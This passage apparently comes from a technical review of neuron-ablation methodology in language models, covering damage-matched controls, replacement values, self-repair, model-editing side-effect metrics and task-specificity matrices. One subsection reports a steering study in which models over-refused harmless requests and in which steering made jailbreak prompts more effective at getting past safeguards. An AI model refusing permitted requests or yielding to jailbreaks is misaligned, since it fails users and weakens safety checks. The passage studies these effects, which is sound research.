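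Another useful control would be to select units in the same way from transcripts of people without aphasia, because weights that matter for almost any English text will often have large gradients whoever is speaking. If damaging these units lowered the score as much as damaging the Broca and Wernicke units did, the effect of the targeted damage would have little to do with either disorder.

An example that looks stronger comes from reward models, which score responses so that developers can use the scores to train a chatbot. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained some reward models to prefer helpful responses and others to prefer harmless ones. In each model, they zeroed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the kind of data it was trained on. This had more effect than zeroing random neurons. In the models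 trained to prefer harmless responses, it lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points on average and slightly raised accuracy on helpfulness tests.

Tanwar and Atanasova infer that neurons for one objective often suppress the other. But the individual helpfulness tests suggest that general damage could also explain an improvement on the other task. The scores below are averages over several models.

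| Model and test | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, AlpacaEval (easy) | 17.8% | 35.4% |
| Harmless, LLMBar (neighbour) | 74.3% | 62.3% |
| Helpful, AlpacaEval (hard) | 95.6% | 74.0% |
| Helpful, LLMBar (manual) | 20.7% | 31.4% |

In all these tests, the model picks the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50%. Ablation lowered high scores and raised low ones. It moved the helpful models closer to 50% on all 11 tests of chat and instruction-following. It moved the harmless models closer on ten, and on the other they stayed within a point of 50%. A model whose judgements had become noisier would show the same pattern. The neurons may still serve the objectives that Tanwar and Atanasova assign to them, but a rise from far below chance is weak evidence that they do.

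### A control that does equal damage

None of these controls fixes the amount of general damage. A damage-matched control would do so by comparing the targeted set with other sets that harm the model equally. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* recommends a comparison of this kind. The procedure below is a proposal for carrying it out on neurons:

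1. Ablate the targeted set S and measure the loss on ordinary text and on several unrelated tasks.
2. Choose other neurons from the same layers and add to the set until ablating it causes the same general loss.
3. Repeat this with many different sets, including some that start from neurons selected for other tasks.
4. Compare the damage to the target task.

If C₁ to Cₙ are the matched sets, the selective part of the damage is approximately

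T_A(S) ≈ D_A(S) − [D_A(C₁) + … + D_A(Cₙ)] / n

Results from *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* show how much the choice of control could change a conclusion. Removing 0.6% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's neurons at random raised its perplexity on web text from 11.78 to 14.86 and lowered its score on a maths test from 49.6% to 22.0%. If researchers ablated 500 supposed maths neurons in this model, perplexity might rise to 14.9 and the maths score fall to 20%. That would be a much larger effect than the usual control would show, since ablating 500 random neurons would barely change either number. But the maths score would be only about two points lower than after the random ablation that did about the same damage to ordinary text.

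Li and Subramani's capacity-conserved control equalises how much of the network researchers remove. Equalising the harm is harder, partly because researchers must choose how to measure it. Removing Qwen3-8B's keystone neurons showed that perplexity can miss most of the harm, so a control matched on perplexity alone could do far less damage than the ablation it is compared with. Researchers should match on written answers as well as on prediction of ordinary text, and leave the target subject out of both measures.

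A very large control set will include some neurons that serve the target. Removing 5% of all neurons at random removes about 5% of those, which makes the test somewhat too strict. Damage can also jump from slight to total when one more neuron is removed, if the model needs the neurons only as a group. In that case, researchers can multiply the neurons' activations by a number between zero and one instead of silencing them, and adjust that number until the general damage matches.

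Passing this test would be good evidence that the failure is not only a symptom of general damage. It would not show that the neurons store anything, so the third view would remain possible.

### What to put in place of the activation

Matching the damage is easier if the ablation does no more incidental harm than it has to. When researchers replace activation aᵢ with another value r, they change the residual stream by

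(r − aᵢ)vᵢ

The four common choices of r remove different things.

| Replacement | Value of r | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The neuron loses its usual level and its response to the input |
| Mean | Its average over a sample of text | It keeps its usual level but stops responding to the input |
| Resampled | Its value on another input | It responds to the wrong input |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt | It responds as if one detail of the prompt were different |

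Suppose a neuron's activation averages 10 across all text, but is 10.2 on a question about France and 10.1 on the same question about Germany. Zeroing the neuron during the question about France subtracts 10.2vᵢ from the stream. Replacing its activation with the mean subtracts only 0.2vᵢ, and using its value for Germany subtracts 0.1vᵢ. Most of what zeroing removes is therefore the constant 10vᵢ, which is unrelated to France. Later layers have learned to work with that constant present, so setting the neuron to zero, a value the model never normally sees, can disturb their response to every input and cause general degradation.

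Sun and colleagues found an extreme case in Llama 2, where zeroing four massive activations ruined the model and replacing them with their averages did no harm. But an average can also be an abnormal value. A neuron whose activation is usually close to −1 or +1 may have a mean of zero, a value it almost never takes. Even if every average is normal for its own neuron, a thousand neurons may never take their average values at the same time.

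Counterfactual replacement avoids much of this difficulty because its values come from a real and very similar prompt, so a general-purpose neuron that responds equally to both prompts hardly changes. But researchers will also miss neurons that matter equally for France and Germany, such as one that helps the model recognise questions about capitals. A null result therefore means only that the neurons do not carry the difference between the two prompts.

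Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values. They divide the harm from ablation into the loss of information that the neuron would have supplied and the noise that an abnormal value adds. Any constant loses the same information, so differences between constants should reflect the noise. Besides the usual values, they tested the value that a neuron takes most often, which they call the peak.

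Randomly chosen attention neurons were replaced in steps of 10% in three language models and an image classifier. For resampling, the language models were fed random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model. The table gives the average loss in nats on a varied collection of text when half of the attention neurons are replaced, and a higher loss is worse.

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa |
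|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 1.89 | 3.75 |
| Peak | 2.93 | 2.35 | 5.00 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 | 5.19 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 | 5.33 |
| Random characters | 4.53 | 4.52 | 8.68 |
| Random tokens | 4.89 | 4.71 | 7.85 |
| Generated text | 4.26 | 5.88 | 10.09 |

In Mistral, replacing half of the neurons' values with peak values added 0.46 nats, while using values from generated text added 3.99 nats, nearly nine times as much. Setting them to zero added 0.60 nats. If the division into information and noise is right, at least about a quarter of that damage came from using zero as the replacement value.

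Peak values did not always preserve accuracy best. With 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons replaced, its accuracy was 11.2% with zeros and 6.4% with peaks. Resampling gave poor results, but Pochinkov and colleagues took the values from unrelated and often meaningless input, so those results are not evidence against using counterfactual prompts. Most of the attention neurons they examined had values centred on zero, which helps to explain why zero and mean replacement gave such similar results. The ranking of replacement methods may differ for hidden neurons in an MLP block, because these pass through a nonlinear function that treats positive and negative inputs differently.

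There can also be practical reasons to use zero. Tanwar and Atanasova tried mean replacement, but its effects varied much more between models, so they used zeros throughout. This makes their results easier to compare. But they had selected the neurons with the highest average activations, for which zero is especially abnormal. Setting random neurons to zero would have changed their activations much less on average. This difference may explain part of the gap in effects between their targeted and random sets.

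The two aphasia experiments randomly altered weights instead of simply removing activations. In the results they plot, Wang and colleagues replaced the weights of the targeted units with random numbers, so the units kept adding meaningless output to the model. Yang and colleagues multiplied each weight by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This flips the sign of between 18% and 31% of the affected weights and increases their typical size by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.2. That much noise could hide any difference between naming units and others, which is another reason to read the picture-naming result cautiously.

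### Shifting neurons instead of silencing them

Silencing a neuron can miss a role that another intervention reveals. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender in a multilingual version of BERT. They treated each of the 768 entries in a word's hidden state as a neuron. They used three methods to rank these neurons by importance for an attribute, then altered the highest-ranked ones to see which word the model would predict.

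In most cases, zeroing about 400 neurons in the second layer, or 200 to 300 in the seventh or twelfth, did not change the model's predictions. When errors did appear, the model usually predicted common words such as "and" or "if". With 600 to 700 neurons zeroed, most errors were nonsensical punctuation. The neurons' ranking made no clear difference, and zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons sometimes produced more of the intended errors than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

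Antverg and Belinkov then shifted the neurons towards another value of the attribute:

new h = h + α(q′ − q)

Here h is a neuron's current value, q is its average for words with the present attribute, such as masculine nouns, and q′ is its average for words with the other attribute. The factor α was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and fell to zero for the lowest. Success meant that the model kept the word but changed its attribute, as in "slept" instead of "sleeps".

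For Spanish gender in the second layer, shifting 50 neurons changed 49% of the model's predictions to wrong words, and in 37% of all predictions the error was the intended change of gender. Zeroing 50 neurons from the same ranking produced errors in 1% of predictions and never changed only the gender. From zeroing alone, a reader would have concluded that these neurons had nothing to do with gender.

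A factor of 8 pushes the top neurons well beyond their normal range, so staying within that range cannot explain why the shift succeeds. The direction of the change seems to be what matters. Shifting the lowest-ranked neurons had no effect, but this is a weak control for one of the three methods, which ranked neurons by how much their averages differed between attributes. Its lowest-ranked neurons had almost the same average for q and q′, so the formula hardly moved them. A fairer control would move other neurons by the same distance.

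This evidence helps the case for task-specific neurons more than the case for storage.

### When later layers compensate

Zeroing can also miss a neuron's specific role because later components often compensate for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a neuron normally adds 2 to the score for "Paris". If zeroing it causes a later layer to add 1.5 more than usual, the score falls by only 0.5, and the neuron may look no more important than a randomly chosen one.

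Later layers take the altered residual stream as input, and some of them may promote "Paris" more strongly when the stream does not already favour it. This can happen without any part of the model detecting the damage. This compensation can easily hide a neuron's specific role if several later components can supply the same answer.

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* zeroed hidden states under two conditions. In the ordinary condition, the grammar units were mostly in layers 5 to 7 of 12, and zeroing the selected hidden states did no more harm than zeroing random ones. In the other condition, the model first read a translation of the correct sentence into its other language. The grammar units were then mostly in layers 10 and 11, and zeroing the selected hidden states lowered accuracy by nearly 5%. The researchers suggest that self-repair explains the difference, because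 damage so close to the output leaves too few layers to compensate.

That is plausible, but they did not measure compensation. Random hidden states also did more harm after a translation. If the random sets came evenly from all layers in both conditions, grammar units moving towards the output cannot explain that increase. The translation may have made the task easier to disrupt.

Self-repair is another reason to match controls by layer, since an early neuron has more layers after it that can compensate for its ablation than a late one does. To check for compensation, researchers can ablate the neurons while holding the outputs of all later blocks at their pre-ablation values. If the drop on the target task is much larger than with ablation alone, the later blocks were compensating for part of the neurons' lost contribution. However, fixing these outputs stops the later blocks from responding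 to their input, which puts the model in a state that no ordinary input would produce.

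## Off-target tests and the measures used in model editing

Well-chosen control neurons show whether an ablation's effect on the target task is unusual, but researchers must also decide which other behaviour has to survive before they can call the damage selective. A model that has lost the neurons for France's capital might still name Italy's capital, give France's currency, solve an equation or write a coherent paragraph. Losing each of these abilities would point to a different kind of damage.

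Researchers in model editing had to distinguish specific effects from general degradation early on, because they rewrite a fact in a model's weights and people then use the edited model for everything else. An ablation usually lasts only as long as the experiment, so its side effects are easier to ignore. The tests that editing researchers developed are also useful for ablation, although Hase and colleagues found that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

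### ROME's three scores

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME together with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for testing edits. Each statement comes with rephrased prompts and with neighbourhood prompts, which ask about similar subjects whose answers should not change. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to New York, the tests would look like this:

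| Score | Example prompt | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The Eiffel Tower is located in" | "New York" is more likely than "Paris" |
| Paraphrase | "The Eiffel Tower stands in" | "New York" is more likely than "Paris" |
| Neighbourhood | "The Louvre Museum is located in" | "Paris" is more likely than "New York" |

Each score is the percentage of prompts that the model passes. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

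S = 3 / (1/E + 1/P + 1/N)

where E, P and N are the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. Suppose an editing method scores 100, 96 and 75. Its overall score is about 88.9. If the neighbourhood score falls to 10, the overall score drops to about 24.9, whereas an ordinary average would still be 68.7. The harmonic mean therefore prevents a method from making up for ruined neighbours with perfect efficacy.

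Meng and colleagues got a result close to the second case when they fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It scored 100 for efficacy, 96.6 for paraphrase and 10.3 for neighbourhood. Its overall score was 25.5, barely above the unedited model's 23.6. Limiting how far fine-tuning could change the weights raised the neighbourhood score to 78.6 but cut the paraphrase score to 47.9. ROME scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9 on the same three measures, for an overall score of 91.5.

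Later studies do not always combine the scores this way. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the ordinary average in *MoEEdit*. They made 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B with several methods, including limited fine-tuning and AdaLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The harmonic means below are calculated from their figures.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
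|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited fine-tuning | 82.4 | 22.8 | 71.5 | 58.9 | 42.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 51.9 | 49.8 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 49.9 |

Limited fine-tuning scores best on the ordinary average and AdaLoRA on the harmonic mean. But AdaLoRA's result means little, because a model that chose between the two answers at random would score about 50 on all three tests. Results from zsRE, a question-answering dataset whose standard test is whether the model's top prediction is right, suggest that AdaLoRA badly damaged the model. The score on unrelated facts fell from 40.9 to 4.7 after AdaLoRA, but was 41.9 after limited fine-tuning.

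### What a comparison of two answers misses

The neighbourhood score checks only whether the true answer is still more likely than the edited one. Suppose that before an edit, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40 as the location of the Louvre and "New York" 0.01. After the edit, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.01. The model still passes, although the correct answer is now a tenth as likely and the missing 0.36 has gone to words the test doesn't measure.

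General degradation can easily produce this pattern. Damage that weakens both answers equally leaves their order unchanged, however severe it is. Meng and colleagues also report the average difference between the two probabilities, which would fall from 0.39 to 0.03 in this example. The difference is more sensitive, but we cannot tell from it where the lost probability went.

Meng and colleagues also measured fluency by the variety of two-word and three-word sequences in a model's text, which falls when the model repeats itself. They tried the knowledge-neuron edit of Dai and colleagues on GPT-2 XL. The edit barely worked, raising efficacy from 22.2 to 28.7, and it lowered the neighbourhood score only from 78.1 to 72.9. But fluency fell from 626.6 to 570.4, compared with 621.9 for ROME. An edit can therefore damage a model's writing more noticeably than its answers about neighbouring facts,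 even when it has little effect on the target.

Fifteen volunteers who compared texts after 50 edits tended to find ROME's output less fluent than that of limited fine-tuning, although the two methods had almost the same fluency score.

### Nearby facts and random facts

The choice of test facts matters as much as the choice of measure. zsRE draws its off-target facts from a very large pool, so few of them are related to the edit. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered accuracy on these facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, fine-tuning lowered the neighbourhood score from 78.1 to 40.4. Meng and colleagues concluded that the zsRE test was not a sensitive measure of damage, because side effects are most likely to reach similar subjects.

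That conclusion applies to single edits, whose damage may be local. The AdaLoRA result shows that random facts can clearly expose widespread damage. An off-target set for ablation therefore needs both nearby and random facts. Researchers who test only random facts may report neurons used for all European capitals as neurons for Paris. But they still need random facts to tell whether the damage extends beyond the nearby ones.

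### Mentioning the edited subject

Another weakness of neighbourhood prompts is that they never mention the subject of the edit. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small GPT-2 model that ROME had edited to place the Louvre in Rome. Mentioning the Louvre then made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

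Their benchmark, CounterFact+, therefore places the edit statement before each neighbourhood prompt. One test reads: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The edit concerns only Darrieux, so the answer should still be French. They tested ROME, limited fine-tuning and MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads the change over several layers. They ran each test after a single edit.

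| Model and method | Neighbourhood score | With the edit statement first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL: unedited | 78% | 52% |
| Limited fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |
| ROME | 76% | 14% |
| MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-J: unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Limited fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited models also did worse, probably because models tend to repeat what they have just read, so edited and unedited models should be compared on the same prompts. On the ordinary test, GPT-J scored 4 points lower after ROME. With the edit statement first, the gap was 30 points. The gap grew from 1 point to 23 for MEMIT, and from 4 to 9 for limited fine-tuning.

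Limited fine-tuning looks best on the harder test, but it often fails on paraphrases of its own edit. A weak intervention, including a weak ablation, has fewer side effects partly because it does less, so off-target damage means little unless researchers also report the damage to the target.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compared the models' predictions for every token in the vocabulary, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

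KL = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / P*(w)]

P(w) is the probability of token w before the edit and P*(w) is the probability after it. The divergence is zero if the edit leaves every token's probability unchanged. In the Louvre example, suppose that all tokens other than "Paris" and "New York" gain probability in proportion to their original probabilities. The divergence is then about 0.64 nats, even though the model passes the neighbourhood test.

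On GPT-J, placing the edit statement first multiplied the divergence by about 11 for MEMIT, 5 for ROME and 1.6 for limited fine-tuning. These ratios are more trustworthy than the published divergences, which are far too small to fit the formula. ROME's is 0.000018, yet on the same prompts its edits changed the average difference between two answers' probabilities by 23 percentage points. The researchers may have averaged over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing over them, in which case ROME's true divergence would be about 0.9 nats.

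Divergence is a good way to detect side effects, but it rises whether the model's predictions get better or worse, so it needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy.

### When the new answer spreads

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, tested edits of 1,683 facts in GPT-J, one at a time. They ran the test with the edit statement first, and also asked about other attributes of the edited subject. After moving the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, they would ask for its colour. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the true answer was more likely than the edited one. PMET is another method that builds on ROME.

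| Method | Ordinary neighbourhood test | Edit statement first | Other attributes of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 82.4% | 62.0% | 79.7% |
| ROME | 79.5% | 30.4% | 11.9% |
| MEMIT | 82.5% | 30.6% | 17.4% |
| PMET | 81.5% | 39.8% | 27.7% |

The ordinary neighbourhood test showed no harm from MEMIT. But when the edited subject was in the context, all three methods made the model favour the edited answer in well over half of the cases. The model edited with ROME lost much more than one fact about the subject. On questions about other attributes, it gave the edited answer an average probability of 48.4% and the true answer only 3.3%.

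Wang and colleagues trace these failures largely to attention. The edited MLP block produces an unusual signal at the subject's name, and some attention heads in later layers then give that name too much weight. To test this, they ran the edited model with attention weights copied from the original model. Restoring the weights in ten consecutive layers reduced the probability of the edited answer by 54% on one of the two tests and by 90% on the other. A training penalty that keeps attention closer to its original pattern also reduced the problem, with almost no loss of edit success.

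Ablation may not cause this failure, because it usually removes a signal, whereas these edits add a strong one. The test is still useful, because zeroing a neuron changes almost nothing on text where its activation is already close to zero. If neurons respond mainly to the name "France", asking about Italy or chemistry is an easy test, because the neurons contributed almost nothing to those answers.

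Researchers can check this by recording how active the ablated neurons are on every off-target prompt. They can also mention France in unrelated questions and ask for its currency, language and continent. If the model can no longer give those answers or name the capital, the neurons support knowledge of France in general, as the entity neurons of Yona and colleagues would, rather than one fact about it.

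### General ability after many edits

All of these tests check only material closely related to the edit. Recent studies that also measured general abilities found that editing can severely damage them while the standard editing scores remain excellent. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 CounterFact edits, one after another or in batches, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In three of five combinations of model and method, the score on MMLU's four-option general-knowledge questions fell to about chance. Edit success stayed at 100%, and the neighbourhood results looked normal.

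Much of this contradiction probably arises because the measure compares only two answers. Even a badly damaged model can assign a higher probability to the edited answer than to the old one if the edits have pushed it strongly enough in that direction, even if it cannot answer anything else.

Two of the three collapses involved MEMIT or AlphaEdit, which restricts changes to directions that should not affect a chosen set of existing knowledge. Both methods use statistics about the model's normal activations. Anand used the published settings but calculated these statistics from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have made the edits more harmful. After MEMIT edits, Mistral scored at chance but Qwen scored 60.5%, so the outcome also depends heavily on the model.

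Other studies differ on how many edits a model can undergo without losing its general abilities. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that after 100 medical edits with MEMIT, Llama models scored zero on trivia questions and school maths problems, while AlphaEdit preserved most of their general ability. AlphaEdit did worse with more edits. According to *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), making thousands of edits at once with either method substantially reduced performance on maths, sentiment and logical inference.

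Studies can differ on whether the same editing method preserves a model's general abilities. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, MOSE, effectively preserved the general abilities of LLaMA3-8B. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with passages of free text instead of single facts, and found that accuracy on three language tasks was close to zero by 500 edits. Two other methods reached that point after 100. Each study found that its own new method preserved general ability, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

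Each of the three language tasks has only two labels, such as positive and negative, so accuracy near zero suggests a collapse like the one caused by removing critical units.

Model editing can avoid severe damage. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that a model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits, though performance declined more on recognising paraphrases than on the other tasks. The method changes only stored vectors that the model looks up for particular short word sequences, and it penalises large changes to vectors that many inputs use. It thus avoids general-purpose parts of the model, as a selective ablation also needs to do.

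Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They found that methods that change a model's weights consistently damaged its core abilities, and that simply retrieving new facts from an external store worked better in every condition they tried. They suggest that a small edit can spread because a model's hidden representations vary greatly in some directions and hardly at all in others. For direction k, they measure the relative change as

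R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

Here c_k is the change along that direction, and σ_k/√n is the typical size of the model's signal there, measured over n inputs. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the signal in the strongest direction is about 128 million times as large as the signal in the weakest, so a change that is negligible in the strongest direction could be much larger than the signal in the weakest.

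But a large relative change does no harm if later layers hardly use that direction. Ren and colleagues accept this, saying that their theory concerns fragility and does not assume that the weak directions carry meaning. The theory plausibly explains widespread damage and could also apply to ablation, but it does not predict which abilities will be damaged.

These results show that a model can pass every test closely related to an intervention even after losing most of its general ability. They don't imply that ablating a few neurons does as much harm as a thousand edits.

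### When general ability survives but judgement does not

Anand asked edited models about unedited facts and gave them a passage that supported or contradicted the original model's own answer. Each edited model had to favour either its own answer or the passage's. Choosing sensibly between the two matters for systems that look up documents before they answer.

Anand sorted these decisions from most to least confident and measured the model's error rate as less confident decisions were added. The area under the resulting curve rises if a model makes more errors when it is confident. The table shows how much the area rose for Qwen. LoRA trains a small number of added weights and was used here with cautious settings.

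| Change to Qwen | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.80 | 0 |
| Mild random noise | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits with cautious LoRA | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits with MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Severe random noise | 37.25% | 25.97 | 0.088 |

Cautious LoRA did not change the MMLU score but made the model worse at judging evidence. The model's accuracy when answering from conflicting retrieved documents fell from 59.2% to 47.1%.

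The severe noise works like the damage-matched control proposed for ablation. It lowered MMLU scores far more than either editing method did, but raised the area less. General damage, as measured by MMLU, therefore explains the loss of judgement poorly. Perplexity is a closer match for LoRA, which nearly tripled it, but the noise that raised it almost as much still affected judgement somewhat less.

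This is a preprint by a single researcher, and the main test uses only 174 facts. On Mistral, the rise after LoRA varied from 0.047 to 0.149 when only the order of the edits changed, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

The results also show that perplexity and MMLU cannot replace each other. AlphaEdit left Qwen with a perplexity of 30.70, about the same as cautious LoRA, but an MMLU score of 27.5% instead of 62.75%. Removing Qwen3-8B's keystone neurons, discussed earlier, destroyed its benchmark scores but barely raised perplexity.

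### Related abilities under harder conditions

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, offer a useful way to organise such tests. They studied steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's hidden activations as it runs in order to change its behaviour. They divide specificity, meaning that an intervention changes only what it is supposed to, into three parts:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
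- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives. "Control" here has nothing to do with control neurons.
- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives under changed or adversarial conditions.

Goyal and Daumé's main example is overrefusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these requests without making it answer harmful ones. They measured general ability with MMLU, school maths problems and fluency. They then tested the model on harmful requests, both alone and after jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards.

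They compared five steering methods on four models. The table gives the results for partial orthogonalisation, which removes from the steering vector the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. This method is a demanding case because its designers built it to protect the related behaviour. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Maths | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
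|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +9 | −1 | +2 | −3 | −25 |
| Qwen 7B | +7 | −2 | −2 | +5 | −12 |
| Llama 3B | +28 | +2 | +4 | +1 | −9 |
| Gemma 2B | +9 | 0 | 0 | +4 | −10 |

In each model, steering had the intended effect and did little harm to general ability or to ordinary refusals. Only the jailbreak test revealed a serious problem. In Llama 8B, safety with jailbreaks fell by 25 points from 55%, a loss of almost half. The other methods usually had the same weakness.

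Goyal and Daumé suggest that steering helps jailbreaks succeed because a jailbreak makes the hidden activations for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one, and steering makes the model more willing to answer whatever looks harmless. They found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on information in the prompt instead of their memory. The models still answered well from memory when the prompt contained no extra information, but irrelevant or misleading passages distracted them more.

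Some of the evidence for intact general ability is weaker than it looks. Two of the methods lowered Llama 8B's MMLU score by 7 and 8 points. Goyal and Daumé treat these scores as preserved because the drops were not statistically significant, but a test too weak to detect a 7-point loss reliably cannot rule one out. Researchers who claim that an ablation spared other abilities should report the range of losses consistent with their data.

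### Choosing off-target tests for an ablation

These findings suggest testing nearby items, related abilities and ordinary text separately. For example, researchers might ablate neurons that they believe the model uses to recall the capital of France.

| Test | Example | What a failure would suggest | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject | France's currency | The neurons serve France in general | Damage to other capitals |
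| Same relation | The capital of Italy | The neurons serve capitals in general | Damage to other facts about France |
| Same answer | The city where the Louvre stands | The neurons help to produce "Paris" | Damage to facts with other answers |
| Related ability | Explaining a route across Europe | The neurons serve geography more broadly | Failures under harder conditions |
| Unrelated ability | Maths or coding | The damage is general | Damage confined to geography |
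| Ordinary text | Predicting words in news articles | The damage is general | Rare facts and long answers |

Failing one of the first three tests does not show general degradation. If the model also forgets Italy's capital but still answers other questions about both countries, the neurons may be specifically involved in recalling capitals. The researchers would then have to claim a broader role for the neurons, but they could still deny that ablation damaged the whole model.

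Related abilities are the hardest to choose because researchers can disagree about what counts as related. Deciding before the ablation which abilities should survive helps researchers avoid treating any ability that fails as part of the target. The prompts should also include harder cases, such as questions with distracting information, because ordinary prompts may be too easy to reveal partial damage.

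Ordinary text covers the widest range of language, but the average loss over it can hide damage to a small share of tokens. Suppose only one token in 1,000 depends on geography, and an ablation lowers the log probability of each of those tokens by 3 nats. Their probabilities fall by 95%, but the average loss over the whole text rises by only 0.003 nats. A perplexity of 10 would become 10.03, which most researchers would report as no change.

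Combining the results into one score would discard the most useful information. A harmonic mean falls sharply when any one result is very low, but it does not show whether the model lost nearby facts, mathematical skill or fluency. It is better to report each test separately, giving both the log probability of the correct answer and the accuracy of the model's written answers.

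## Comparing damage across many tasks

Even a full set of off-target tests is hard to interpret alone. If ablating the neurons for capital cities lowers a model's score by 30 points on capitals and 8 on addition, the neurons may be specific to capitals, or addition may be harder to disrupt. Ablating the neurons selected for addition as well helps to distinguish these explanations. Liu and colleagues built a grid that extends this comparison to every pair of relations in their study, and Namazifard and Galke did the same for cultures. The conclusion then depends on how researchers score the results.

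### Scoring the matrix

With n tasks, the results form an n × n matrix. Each row corresponds to the units selected for one task, and each column to a task on which researchers test the damaged model. The matrix below uses invented numbers to show accuracy losses in percentage points.

| Units ablated | Capitals | Chemical symbols | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals units | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| Symbols units | 6 | 25 | 8 |
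| Addition units | 6 | 4 | 40 |

The diagonal shows what each task loses without its own units. The specificity gap, the score that Li and Subramani use, compares a diagonal entry with the rest of its column:

gap(A) = D_A(S_A) − average of D_A(S_B) over all other tasks B

Here D_A(S_B) is the accuracy that task A loses when researchers ablate the units selected for task B. The gap for capitals is 30 − 6 = 24 points. A gap near zero means a task depends on its own units no more than on units selected for other tasks.

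The within-to-cross ratio is useful when tasks fall into groups, such as language and arithmetic. It is the average loss when the ablated units and the tested task belong to the same group, divided by the average loss when they belong to different groups. Researchers can leave out the diagonal, where each task is tested without the units chosen for it, because a loss there is expected.

A tiny difference in off-target damage can greatly change a ratio. A loss of 20 points within a group and 0.5 points outside it gives a ratio of 40, but if the outside loss is 1 point, the ratio is 20. The gap between the two losses changes by only half a point. However, the gap depends on how much accuracy a task can lose.

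### How uniform damage can look selective

Suppose a model solves two tasks perfectly. On every question, it gives the correct answer a higher score than the best wrong answer, and the difference between the two is the margin. The margin is 1 on the first task and 3 on the second. An ablation then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the margin of every question in both tasks. The model still answers correctly when the margin stays above zero, so

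accuracy = Φ(margin / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Accuracy falls to about 69% on the first task and 93% on the second.

The ablation added the same amount of noise to both tasks, but accuracy fell by 31 points on the first and 7 on the second, a ratio of 4.6, which looks like selective damage to the first task. Choosing tasks with equal starting accuracy does not prevent this misreading, because both started at 100%. Researchers would need to measure the margins themselves to see that the noise was equal.

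The specificity gap avoids this particular problem by comparing different ablations on the same task. It can still be misleading for a single task if that task's units do more general damage than the others, perhaps because there are more of them. However, those units would also do more damage to the other tasks and so reduce their gaps. If every loss is the sum of the task's fragility and the general harm done by the ablated set,

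D_A(S_B) = f_A + g_B

then the average gap over all tasks is exactly zero. If fragility and harm multiply instead, the average gap equals the covariance between them. It is then positive only if the more fragile tasks tend to have the more harmful sets. An average over a whole matrix is therefore much better evidence of selectivity than one task's gap.

### Double dissociation

In a double dissociation, one lesion harms task A more than task B, and another harms B more than A. Uniform noise cannot produce this in the example above, because the task with a margin of 1 loses more accuracy than the task with a margin of 3 however strong the noise is.

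But general damage can still produce a crossed result if the tasks have different floors. For example, the first task might have two answer options, so guessing scores 50%, while the second has open questions that are almost impossible to guess.

| Invented example | Two-option task | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 100% | 100% |
| Mild general damage | 69% | 93% |
| Severe general damage | 52% | 10% |

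Accuracy falls more on the two-option task under mild damage and more on the open questions under severe damage, even though the two ablations differ only in strength.

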